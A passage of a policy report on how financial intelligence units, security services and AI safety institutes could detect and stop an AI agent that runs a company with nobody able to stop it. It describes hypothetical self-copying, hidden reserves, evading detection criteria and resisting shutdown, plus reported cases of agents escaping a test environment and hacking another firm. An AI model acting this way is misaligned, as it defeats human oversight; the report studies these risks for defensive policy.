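A second source of data could greatly reduce the number of alerts an agency has to review. If cloud providers' records supported a separate screen with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first screen's, running it on the 10,018 alerts would leave about 16 real ones and 50 false ones. One person could review those in a few weeks. In practice, the two screens would share many errors, because a frugal founder with a large computing bill looks odd to both the bank and the cloud provider. Still, a second kind of record would probably help more than another dozen reviewers.

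### Skills that analysts lack

An analyst reviewing the file on the company in country A would first have to judge whether a person controls the account. FIU staff know about front directors, but they normally look for the hidden person who gives the director orders. Here the analyst would have to establish that no such person exists, and could not do so from payments. Better evidence would be who holds the passwords, who gets a message when something breaks, and whether anyone has ever stopped the agent. The simplest test might be to ask the director to pause the agent for an hour. MROS could not do this, because it does not question the people named in its reports. It sends requests to banks and other financial firms, and it sent 1,096 requests in 2025.

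The analyst would also need to understand what the company buys with its $34,000 a month. If the money pays for access to a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see how the agent uses the model and can cut off its access. If the company rents processors and runs a downloadable model on them, no developer can do either, and the agent could move to another provider with everything it needs. Both arrangements might appear on the bank statement as payments to the same cloud company, so the analyst would need the itemised bill and enough technical knowledge to read it.

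Questioning the developer takes a different kind of knowledge. An analyst would have to know which logs to request, how long the developer keeps them and whether the developer has tested its claim that the agent "can't copy itself". Unlike banks, which have dealt with FIUs for decades, most AI developers don't know what an FIU request looks like. An analyst without a technical background would have to take the developer's word. AI safety institutes have people who do this kind of work, but FIUs rarely need such staff.

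A German case from 2024 shows that FIU analysts can connect scattered accounts but depend on leads to do so. A bank reported a customer in February, and the unit found nothing that the authorities didn't already know. In July a tax office forwarded an anonymous complaint with internal documents and chat records. Analysts used these to connect earlier reports and tie 44 bank accounts and eight accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges to one man. FIU Deutschland describes the difficulty as analysing a structure that looked legal from the outside. The analysts did this well, but they had a suspected fraud to look for and documents from an insider, and an AI-run company has no staff who might become informants.

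FIUs can learn a technical subject when they have to. MROS identified 297 reports involving cryptocurrency in 2020 and 2,873 in 2025. It now holds a yearly symposium on the subject, which about 280 people attended in 2025. The FIUs that MROS surveyed are hiring data scientists, software engineers and data analysts, some of whom would understand an AI agent better than a traditional investigator. But analysts learned about cryptocurrency from thousands of real cases, while a team working on uncontrolled AI would have to train on invented ones. American analysts would also have less information to practise with, since companies formed in the United States no longer report their owners to FinCEN.

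### What FIUs' own AI tools can relieve

FIUs are using AI mainly to deal with the volume of reports. FinCEN planned to release two tools in 2026. One, FinChat, lets its staff ask questions and get answers drawn from bank reports and other records. The other lets outside users search the written part of suspicious activity reports by meaning as well as by exact words. Searching by meaning would help find signs of AI risk that bank employees describe in different words. For example, it could bring together a report that a director "could not describe the product" and another that the customer "referred all questions to an automated assistant".

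MROS has automated smaller tasks, such as confirming receipt of reports, and is testing a system that scores reports by risk. Germany's unit has added software that looks for anomalies and maps networks of accounts. It used network mapping in the cryptocurrency case to show how wallets, companies and bank accounts were connected. The same software could find several companies that share a director, a cloud account or a wallet, which might be the first sign that an agent had copied itself.

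Tools that sort reports by risk could make AI signals easier to miss. The FATF found that Germany's system relied on a keyword search, and that in 2022 the system linked only 15.8 per cent of reports to one of the unit's priority risks. A report with no suspected crime would contain few of the keywords and would probably stay in the database unread. A scoring system could also miss AI signals. A Swiss risk assessment compiled by MROS found that the most important question about a company is whether it does any real business. The company in country A does plenty, so a score based on this finding would rate it as fairly safe. An FIU would need to write separate criteria for AI risk and check them regularly.

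Software also depends on the information banks enter. The German government told parliament in 2023 that banks often filled in compulsory fields incorrectly, so the FIU could not calculate the value of the payments in its backlog. Since March 2026, German rules have let the system automatically reject reports with missing compulsory fields. This check will not detect when a bank enters a front director's name in the field for the person in charge.

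The law may limit these tools too. In February 2023 Germany's constitutional court ruled that automated analysis of personal data intrudes on the rights of everyone whose data it uses, and so needs a statutory basis. The government considered the existing law sufficient for FIU Analytics but was still checking whether to clarify it. Searching every company's records for firms that pay no wages would affect far more people than checking one reported customer, so a legislature that wants such searches should authorise them explicitly.

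AI tools could help most with the reviews. If software collected the company records, summarised the account and prepared questions for the bank, an analyst might need 20 minutes per alert instead of three hours. The 10,018 alerts in the hypothetical case would then take about two staff-years. But the software would rely on the same bank file, which does not show whether anyone can stop the agent. For the few alerts that still looked worrying, someone with the authority to demand answers would have to contact the director, the cloud provider and the developer.

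## Giving the mandate to national-security services

National-security services collect secret information about threats to the state. The best-known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence branch of the FBI in the United States, MI5 in the United Kingdom, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). These services can open a file without suspecting a crime, which would remove the obstacle that kept the FIU from passing on the company's file. But most of them need to suspect somebody, such as a foreign government or a terrorist group, and the company in country A may have nobody behind it.

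### What a service can do that an FIU cannot

Unlike an FIU, a national-security service can recruit informants and, with the right warrant, intercept messages or break into computers. Unlike bank records, the traffic to and from the agent's servers might show whether any person controls it, because it would reveal whether anyone logs in to give instructions. An agent whose owner could stop it but never does would look much the same as one that nobody controls, so someone would still have to ask whether such an owner exists.

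Services also work faster across borders than FIUs do. The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the main set of rules for American intelligence, gives the CIA, the FBI and other agencies standing relationships with foreign services. It also lets the director of national intelligence, who heads the American services, make intelligence agreements with foreign governments. A duty officer at a service can phone a counterpart in country B the same night, while an FIU may wait six weeks for even a partial answer from abroad. The NSA has kept an operations centre open day and night since the 1970s, which helps when the target also works through weekends.

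National-security services have less power to act than their reputation suggests. MI5 officers cannot arrest anyone or freeze an account, and they rely on the police for both. CSIS cannot make arrests either, but since 2015 it has been able to take its own measures to reduce a threat, such as persuading a firm to drop a customer. It needs a judge's warrant if the measure would otherwise break the law or limit a constitutional right. The CIA can carry out covert action if the president approves, but covert action is defined as influencing political, economic or military conditions abroad, which hardly covers switching off a rented server.

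A security service can often act fastest by asking a company for help. A cloud company will probably look harder at an account after a call from its own country's security service than after a letter from a foreign FIU, and its terms of business usually let it suspend a customer.

National-security services have more technical staff than FIUs, and they are gaining experience with AI. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum that tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, work more closely with AI companies and protect the best models from foreign theft. But using AI models and protecting them from spies require different skills from judging whether anyone can stop an AI agent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former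 chief AI officer of the NSA, seems to recognise this gap. Nguyen would bring in an outside centre that already tests advanced AI, such as Sandia National Laboratories, to help decide which risks companies should test for.

### Three mandates, and an AI that works for nobody

Executive Order 12333 defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or of international terrorists. An AI agent is none of these, although it might work for one. The order's definition of counterintelligence is narrower, covering work against international terrorism and against spying, sabotage or assassination carried out on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons.

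The order's definition of "national intelligence" looks more promising because it covers any "matter bearing on United States national or homeland security", whatever its cause, but it applies only to information that already counts as intelligence. Intelligence "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and a government lawyer could argue that "includes" allows for another kind. That argument would be a weak basis for collecting a company's records, because the definition mainly determines which information agencies must share and the director may coordinate.

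If the company were American, the order would protect it further. A corporation set up in the United States is a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Services may collect information about such a company only under procedures the attorney general has approved. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the company's domestic activities. The procedures do allow services to collect information needed to protect people's safety, which might help once an agent had begun to do damage.

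Congress has dealt with a similar gap before. American law on secret surveillance used to require that a suspected terrorist be acting for a foreign power or group. In 2004, Congress dropped this requirement for foreigners who seemed to be acting alone. The Justice Department later told Congress that it had never used this "lone wolf" provision, which lapsed in 2020. Legislators can evidently write a mandate for a threat with no organisation behind it, but this one still applied to a person planning violence.

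A president could expand the definition of foreign intelligence in Executive Order 12333 to include uncontrolled AI systems without Congress. But the National Security Act has nearly the same definition, and only Congress can change it. Congress would also have to change the laws that give the services access to bank data.

British law is much more flexible. The *Security Service Act 1989* makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. The words "in particular" show that this list is not complete, and the Act does not define national security. In *Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords accepted that a threat can be indirect and that judges should give great weight to ministers' assessment of it. The government could therefore conclude that an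 AI system nobody can stop is a threat to national security, and MI5 could probably investigate without a new law.

MI5's other functions are less useful here. One is to protect the country's economic well-being, but only from people outside the British Islands. Another, which Parliament added through the *Security Service Act 1996*, is to support the police against serious crime. That addition is a precedent for naming AI explicitly if ministers didn't want to rely on the general wording. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, has a mandate to gather information about the actions or intentions of "persons" abroad, so it would first have to identify a person to investigate.

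MI5's mandate is broad, but the law limits what information it can obtain and disclose. The European Court of Human Rights summarises these limits in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about British surveillance. MI5's head must ensure that the service obtains only the information it needs for its functions, and discloses it only for those functions, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for criminal proceedings. MI5 would therefore have to explain why it needed a law-abiding firm's bank statements.

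The Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act has a closed list. CSIS may investigate activities that it reasonably suspects of being "threats to the security of Canada", and the Act recognises four kinds:

- espionage or sabotage against Canada or its interests
- foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are secret, deceptive or threatening
- serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose
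- covert unlawful acts to undermine the system of government, or efforts to overthrow it by violence

Selling software is not among the activities on this list. Most of the list does not specify who must carry out the activity, so an AI agent that shut down a power station might count as a saboteur even if it worked for nobody, though a court could decide that sabotage requires human intention.

| Law | What the mandate depends on | Does it cover an AI with nobody behind it? |
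|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 12333 | A foreign government, organisation or person, or international terrorists | Probably not |
| UK Security Service Act 1989 | National security, with examples | Yes, if the government judges the AI to be a threat |
| Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act | Four listed kinds of threat | Only if it does something on the list, such as sabotage |

In practice, a service might be able to open a file on the company under any of these laws, because a nominal director, heavy payments abroad and no visible owner are also signs of a foreign intelligence front. The service would then look for the hidden operator. If it established that there was none, an American or Canadian service would lose its legal reason to continue, even though such a company is what the AI mandate is meant to catch.

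### How bank data reaches the services

American intelligence agencies already have access to bank reports. Section 5319 of Title 31 requires the Treasury to provide them when the head of such an agency asks, as long as the purpose is consistent with the reporting laws. Congress added intelligence agencies to this section after the September 11 attacks. The reporting laws link intelligence work to terrorism, so a request about an uncontrolled AI system would need some other justification. The FBI, which is both a police force and an intelligence service, can search FinCEN's database directly for either kind of work.

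The Treasury also has its own intelligence service, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Executive Order 12333 lets this office collect information only openly or from public sources. The office depends on others for confidential information, and FinCEN is an obvious supplier because both answer to the same under secretary. FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* records a transfer of $4,587,456 to the office in fiscal 2025 to expand "FinCEN TFIN and related capabilities". TFIN is the Treasury's network for top-secret intelligence. The transfer therefore probably gave FinCEN's staff better access to secret material, but it is only weak evidence that FinCEN sent the office more bank reports.

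In 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that FinCEN employees had accused the Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis of searching Americans' financial records without legal authority, which the Treasury denied. An AI mandate would give the office another reason to search those records, so Congress would first need to decide who may see which records.

The FBI can also demand records directly from a bank through a national security letter. The letter needs no judge's approval, and the FBI can usually forbid the bank to tell the customer. An official must certify that the FBI wants the records to protect against international terrorism or secret foreign intelligence work. Since 2015, the letter has also had to name a particular customer, entity or account. The FBI could use a letter to get the company's records while it suspected a foreign spy, but not to look for every firm that pays no wages.

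In the UK, section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to an intelligence service to help with any of its functions, not just counter-terrorism, without breaching a duty of confidence. A British bank worried about a software firm could probably tell MI5 directly, but it doesn't have to, and its staff might not think of doing so.

Canada perhaps has the best model. Its FIU, FINTRAC, must give CSIS certain details of a transaction when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they would be relevant to threats to the security of Canada. FINTRAC does not also have to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. Canada has stayed in both the FATF and the Egmont Group with this rule in place, which supports the view that a country may let its FIU disseminate information on grounds other than crime.

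Canada's financial reporting law uses the CSIS Act's definition of a security threat. A single amendment adding uncontrolled AI systems to that definition would let CSIS investigate them and require FINTRAC to pass on what it found. FINTRAC must record its reasons for each disclosure and sends only listed details, such as names, accounts and amounts. CSIS cannot browse the database and needs a judge's approval to see more.

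FINTRAC might already have the right data. Canadian banks report every international transfer of C$10,000 or more to FINTRAC, whether or not it looks suspicious. If the company were Canadian and paid its $34,000 monthly cloud bill by bank transfer, FINTRAC would receive a report of the payment. If the company paid by card, or split the bill between several small providers, FINTRAC might receive no report.

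### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

The main precedent for an intelligence programme based on law-abiding people's payments is American. Soon after 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks in most of the world. SWIFT kept a copy of its messages at a centre in Virginia, where they were subject to American law. The Treasury issued the subpoenas under emergency economic powers, without a judge's approval.

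Each subpoena covered a large body of messages, most of them about people with no connection to terrorism. The Treasury kept the messages in a separate database. Analysts could search only for a person or account already suspected of a link to terrorism, and had to record what the link was. SWIFT negotiated the right for its own representatives to watch the searches and stop any they thought improper. A match might show that a known suspect had sent money to someone unknown, who then became a new lead.

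The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. Belgium's privacy regulator found that SWIFT had broken data protection law. From the end of 2009, SWIFT kept messages between European banks on servers in Europe, so the Treasury could no longer reach them without Europe's agreement. In February 2010, the European Parliament rejected an interim deal by 378 votes to 196. In July it approved a revised agreement, which took effect on 1 August, nearly nine years after the programme began.

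The agreement limits the data to terrorism and its financing. Europol, the EU's police agency, must check that each American request is as narrow as possible. Analysts need evidence of a link to terrorism before each search, and they may not mine the data for patterns. After five years, the Treasury must delete any messages that no search has extracted. An EU-appointed overseer in Washington can block searches.

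Reviewers have since disagreed about how well this works. In 2011, Europol's own data protection supervisors found that the American requests were too abstract for Europol to check properly, yet it had approved them all. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 suggested that the NSA had also been getting into SWIFT's network directly, the European Parliament narrowly voted to call for the agreement's suspension. The European Commission investigated, found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement. Its regular joint reviews with the Treasury have been favourable, and the 2019 review counted about 70,000 leads for European authorities in just under three years. In 2020, the chair of the American privacy oversight board also judged the programme valuable and its controls good. European police forces asked for many of the searches, so these favourable judgements are probably not all self-praise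 by governments, although a count of leads does not show how many plots were stopped.

The precedent is less encouraging for AI risk than its success suggests. The programme's searches start with a name, and nobody has named the company as a suspect. Finding it would require searching for a pattern, such as large computing bills and no wages, and the agreement forbids such searches. A similar programme could help once someone had identified an agent and wanted to know where else its money went. SWIFT's messages might show the company's transfers to countries B and C, but not its card payments or anything it paid in stablecoins. Even with good evidence, the United States could not use the existing European data for this, because the agreement covers only terrorism.

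### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, the United States put its director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of its AI policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads a new task force with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force, which President Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred name for AI, reports to him and his chief of staff.

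The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is close to loss of control.

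*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned system through which AI labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build it. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. No new laws or rules came up at the first meeting, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) also finds that the task force is concentrating on existing law.

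None of these duties involves financial data. The nearest connection is Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, whom *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists as a member. His department contains both FinCEN and the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Clayton could also ask the Treasury for bank reports about AI agents. Executive Order 12333 gives the director of national intelligence access to all information relevant to national security that departments hold, except where the law excludes it, so the Treasury's lawyers would have to decide whether the reporting laws allowed the request.

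Reports from labs would miss an agent that runs a downloaded model on rented machines, and payments may be one of the few traces it leaves. For that reason, the task force could reasonably ask for financial data. But the limits on using bank records would be much weaker if that use began with a request from a White House task force than if Congress had debated it.

### Secrecy, trust and the banks

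Secrecy has a practical advantage because an AI agent can read whatever an FIU publishes. If officials announced that paying no wages was a warning sign, an agent could put somebody on a small salary the following month. A national-security service could keep its criteria secret and change them without notice. But it would still have to tell banks what to look for, and thousands of compliance officers would then know. The criteria would stay secret only if the service collected the banks' data in bulk and searched it itself, which is more intrusive.

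Secret programmes have overseers, including parliamentary committees, inspectors general and, for some powers, judges. The SWIFT programme had controls while it was still secret, but it gained its limits on data retention and its European overseer only after newspapers exposed it. The American privacy board that later reviewed the programme lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed most of its members. A legislature should not assume that an overseer will still be functioning in ten years.

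Critics have good evidence for their fear of domestic surveillance. In 2007, the US Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 FBI case files that involved national security letters and found that 17 of them contained possible violations the FBI had not reported. Many were careless rather than malicious, but careless violations would still matter under an AI mandate because most of the companies affected would be domestic and lawful. An FIU reviewing the roughly 10,000 false alerts from the hypothetical screen would see the kind of files it already holds, while a national-security service could add intercepted messages to each one. A government could reduce this risk by letting the service see only cases that another agency had already checked, but then the other agency would be the one receiving the signal.

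Banks also learn little from security services. Unless a bank finds out whether its reports were right, it will keep flagging the same frugal founders. FIUs also give poor feedback, but they do publish typical cases and meet with banks. Canada partly addressed the problem in 2024 by allowing CSIS to brief companies and other outsiders to help them withstand threats, but CSIS is not allowed to give them another Canadian company's name. It could therefore describe a type of agent to a bank, but not confirm that the customer the bank reported was one.

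Foreign governments would also have doubts. To investigate the company, country A's service needs records from a cloud provider in country B, and those records reveal who the provider's customers are and how much computing they buy. Country B could easily suspect that the inquiry was a cover for industrial spying. Nguyen argues that allies need to see the American task force's arrangements as legitimate, and recommends giving bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute a forum for comment. Close partners might trust a service's assurances. The SWIFT affair suggests that other countries can come to trust them too, but there the Europeans had data the Americans badly wanted and could set conditions. A small country with one large exchange would have less bargaining power and might refuse.

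### The company in a service's hands

Suppose country A extends its security service's mandate to AI systems that nobody can stop and lets the FIU forward reports on them. The service can then lawfully receive the bank's report. It would still need the consent of foreign FIUs to see any records they supplied earlier.

The service would probably set the report aside at first, because it also has terrorists and hostile states to follow, and a company with satisfied customers would look harmless by comparison. It would give the report higher priority if it received further evidence, such as a tip that the agent had started a copy of itself under another name. The service could then move very quickly. It would contact its partner in country B, which has the legal power to get the provider's records and would find the second account within a day or two. The provider would then suspend both accounts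 at the partner's request.

Acting at once could be a mistake if nobody has yet found the reserve in country C, because the agent might have another copy that the reserve could keep running. A service would know this problem from spy cases, where officers often watch a network for months before they arrest anyone. It might prefer to leave the agent running and trace the money. This would be sensible if the agent only sells software, and dangerous if it is getting harder to stop. The service would need someone who understands the model to judge which is the case. If country C's service is not a partner, or doesn't believe the explanation, waiting may not uncover the reserve.

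The service could also wrongly shut down a company. The director might be a founder who automated nearly everything, gave the bank vague answers when it called, and could have stopped the agent at any time. His servers would be off and his customers leaving, and the provider might be unable to tell him why. If he sued, the government could ask the court to hear its evidence in secret. Country A could reduce this risk by requiring a judge to approve any shutdown, or to review it within a few days if the service could not wait. Someone would also have to visit the director first and ask him to pause the agent, but a service that wanted to keep its interest secret would be reluctant to do that.

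## Giving the mandate to AI safety institutes or AI regulators

A security service that wanted to shut down the company would first need someone to judge whether anyone could stop the company's agent. Most of the government's experts on that question work elsewhere. Some work at AI safety institutes, which rely largely on developers' permission to test advanced models. Others work at AI regulators, which can demand documents and impose fines. The best-known bodies of both kinds have no right to see bank reports. They receive reports of AI accidents, but those reports depend on a developer noticing that something has gone wrong.

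### Institutes that test by agreement

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 inside a government department, without passing a law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and recruiting good technical staff on lower pay than companies offer. By 2025 it had more than 100 such staff. But the institute cannot make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its early access to new models is under threat.

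Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. One director lasted a few days in April and the next a few months. The centre has had only an acting head since then, and it has stopped publishing its test results. It is also not yet established in law, though a House committee advanced a bill in June that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

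The centre is also moving closer to the president. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a reported plan to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money. For bank reports, the critics' concern matters more than the possible funding, because the White House has already found new uses for these reports.

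Both institutes test models, which is useful experience for judging an agent, although the two jobs differ. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament about incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Staff who have watched an agent get round its instructions would ask better questions about the company in country A than a bank examiner would, but they have much less practice at finding out whether a director is telling the truth.

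The British arrangement may soon change. In October 2026, the government announced a set of AI security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that they include changes to legislation and new incident response. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a clause that ministers proposed the same month for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. These powers would help if a developer refused to answer questions, but they would not give the government access to the bank records of the developer's customers.

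### Regulators with legal powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of any of these bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, lists its main powers: demanding documents and information (Article 91), evaluating a model and requiring access to it (Article 92), ordering corrective measures (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

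Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office's money comes out of the Commission's own budget, so any extra work on bank reports would compete for funding with the Commission's other work.

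These powers apply to companies that provide models. The company in country A only uses one, and the office has no power to demand its bank statements. An order under Article 93 would also be far too broad, because it would restrict or withdraw the model for every other customer too. The office would probably ask the provider to close that company's account instead.

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on businesses that use AI. Those rules concentrate on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and EU lawmakers have postponed many of them until December 2027. Selling software is not a high-risk use. By March 2026, about seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

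### Incident reports begin with the developer

AI regulators already receive some warnings under three laws that require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
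| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority |

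A voluntary EU code of practice sets more exact deadlines for Europe. Developers that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If a model copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's systems, that would count as a cybersecurity breach.

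Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives the Californian deadlines, and KPMG (2026) identifies the recipient. The two states' laws are otherwise mostly the same. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, both define catastrophic risk the same way. Both also apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

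The text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

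A model that evades its developer's or user's control is a catastrophic risk under the Act only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company in country A has injured nobody, and if its agent deceives anyone, it deceives the bank rather than the developer. Neither state's law would require anyone to report the company, even if the developer knew all about it.

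An incident in July 2026 shows how high these thresholds are. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. It is legally unclear whether the agents deceived their developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. The break-in looks more like a reportable breach under the EU code, although most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

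Lower thresholds would still leave a gap, because a developer cannot report an agent that runs a downloaded model on rented machines. If an agent divided its work among three developers' models, each developer would see only a fragment of what it was doing. Payments might reveal either kind of agent, which is the best argument for sharing bank data with an AI safety institute or regulator.

New York and California also let members of the public report incidents, and the Commission has a complaints tool for suspected breaches of the AI Act. A worried bank employee could in theory use any of these channels. But the employee doesn't suspect a violation of the law, so the American legal protection for banks that report possible violations wouldn't apply, and the bank's lawyers would probably forbid a report that named the company. New York's office must also review reports from developers but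 only "may" review those from the public.

### An AI office inside a financial regulator

New York has, unusually, put its AI office inside the department that supervises its banks. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, joined in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

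Large developers will pay proportional shares of the office's costs, so it does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. Every three months, they must also send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office can choose to share incident reports with other government bodies, and the reports are exempt from the state freedom-of-information law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and has set up an AI unit to do so, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

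The RAISE Act lets the AI office share information but creates no route for it to receive bank reports. Examiners at the Department of Financial Services can read suspicious activity reports when they inspect a bank, but federal rules let a state official disclose such a report only where this is necessary for official duties consistent with the Bank Secrecy Act. An examiner who came across the report on the company could not simply pass it to Gilman.

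DIGIT supervises developers and the examiners supervise banks, so neither supervises the company, which is a bank's customer and uses a developer's model. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, national financial supervisors generally oversee the high-risk AI that banks use themselves but have no comparable role over AI that the banks' customers use.

Still, New York has removed some of the practical obstacles. Both groups answer to the same superintendent, and the department has experience keeping bank information confidential. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* describes a notice from the department that a powerful new model can be a reason for banks and insurers to update their risk assessments. That notice is about hacking, but a similar letter could ask banks how they would recognise a customer that nobody controls. Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier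 AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that New York share developers' confidential reports with other states over a platform that financial regulators already use.

There are two reasons not to copy New York yet. Hochul wants DIGIT to be a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" (quoted in the National Law Review), and its work would also cover social media, chatbots and pricing algorithms. An office with so many interests could easily use bank data for other purposes. It might also lose its legal basis, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

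### What it would take to receive bank reports

An AI institute that wanted to read bank reports would need a statute making it a lawful recipient of AI-risk reports and no others. An agreement with the financial intelligence unit (FIU) would not be enough, because an agreement cannot override the laws that limit where the FIU may send a file.

The statute would also have to make leaks a crime. In the United States, an official who discloses a suspicious activity report without authority can go to prison for up to five years. Institutes already keep developers' secrets, and many of their specialists have worked for AI companies or will later. Such a person could learn from a bank report which customers a former employer's rival had won. The institute would need rules on who may see each file, and probably a waiting period before staff who had read the files could join a developer.

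Secrecy is also a problem, because the institute would often learn most by asking the developer about a customer, and asking reveals that someone has reported that customer. If the developer then closes the account, the closure warns the agent. The statute would have to state what the institute may tell a developer, and should probably let the institute ask the developer to keep an account open for a few days.

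An institute with enough funding can buy secure computers, and institutes that hold unreleased models already have some. The bank reports would need a separate system that logs every search.

Institutes would find it harder to supply investigators than engineers. An engineer can tell from an invoice what kind of model an agent runs, but an investigator has to visit the company's director, take a statement and notice when the answers change. Three or four people on loan from the police or the tax office might be enough. They would have to learn that an honest director may not know who controls the company.

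To stop the money, British police can ask a magistrate to freeze an account if they reasonably suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or will fund it. The company's money fits neither description, so an institute could not get the account frozen even with police help. Parliament would have to add a ground for freezing accounts that covers uncontrolled AI systems and require a judge to apply it.

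Shutting off an AI agent's model may be easier than freezing its money. Spangler describes a bill in Congress that would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down their systems. Such a shutdown would work only while the agent used a model on a developer's servers.

### Whether developers would stop cooperating

People who work with the institutes have a serious objection to giving them this mandate. The British institute sees new models because developers choose to show them. If it also investigated their customers and could ask courts to freeze accounts, developers might treat it like the police, bringing lawyers to meetings and sharing models late or not at all. The government would then lose its early view of dangerous models and gain bank reports that are nearly all false alarms. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, already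 describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

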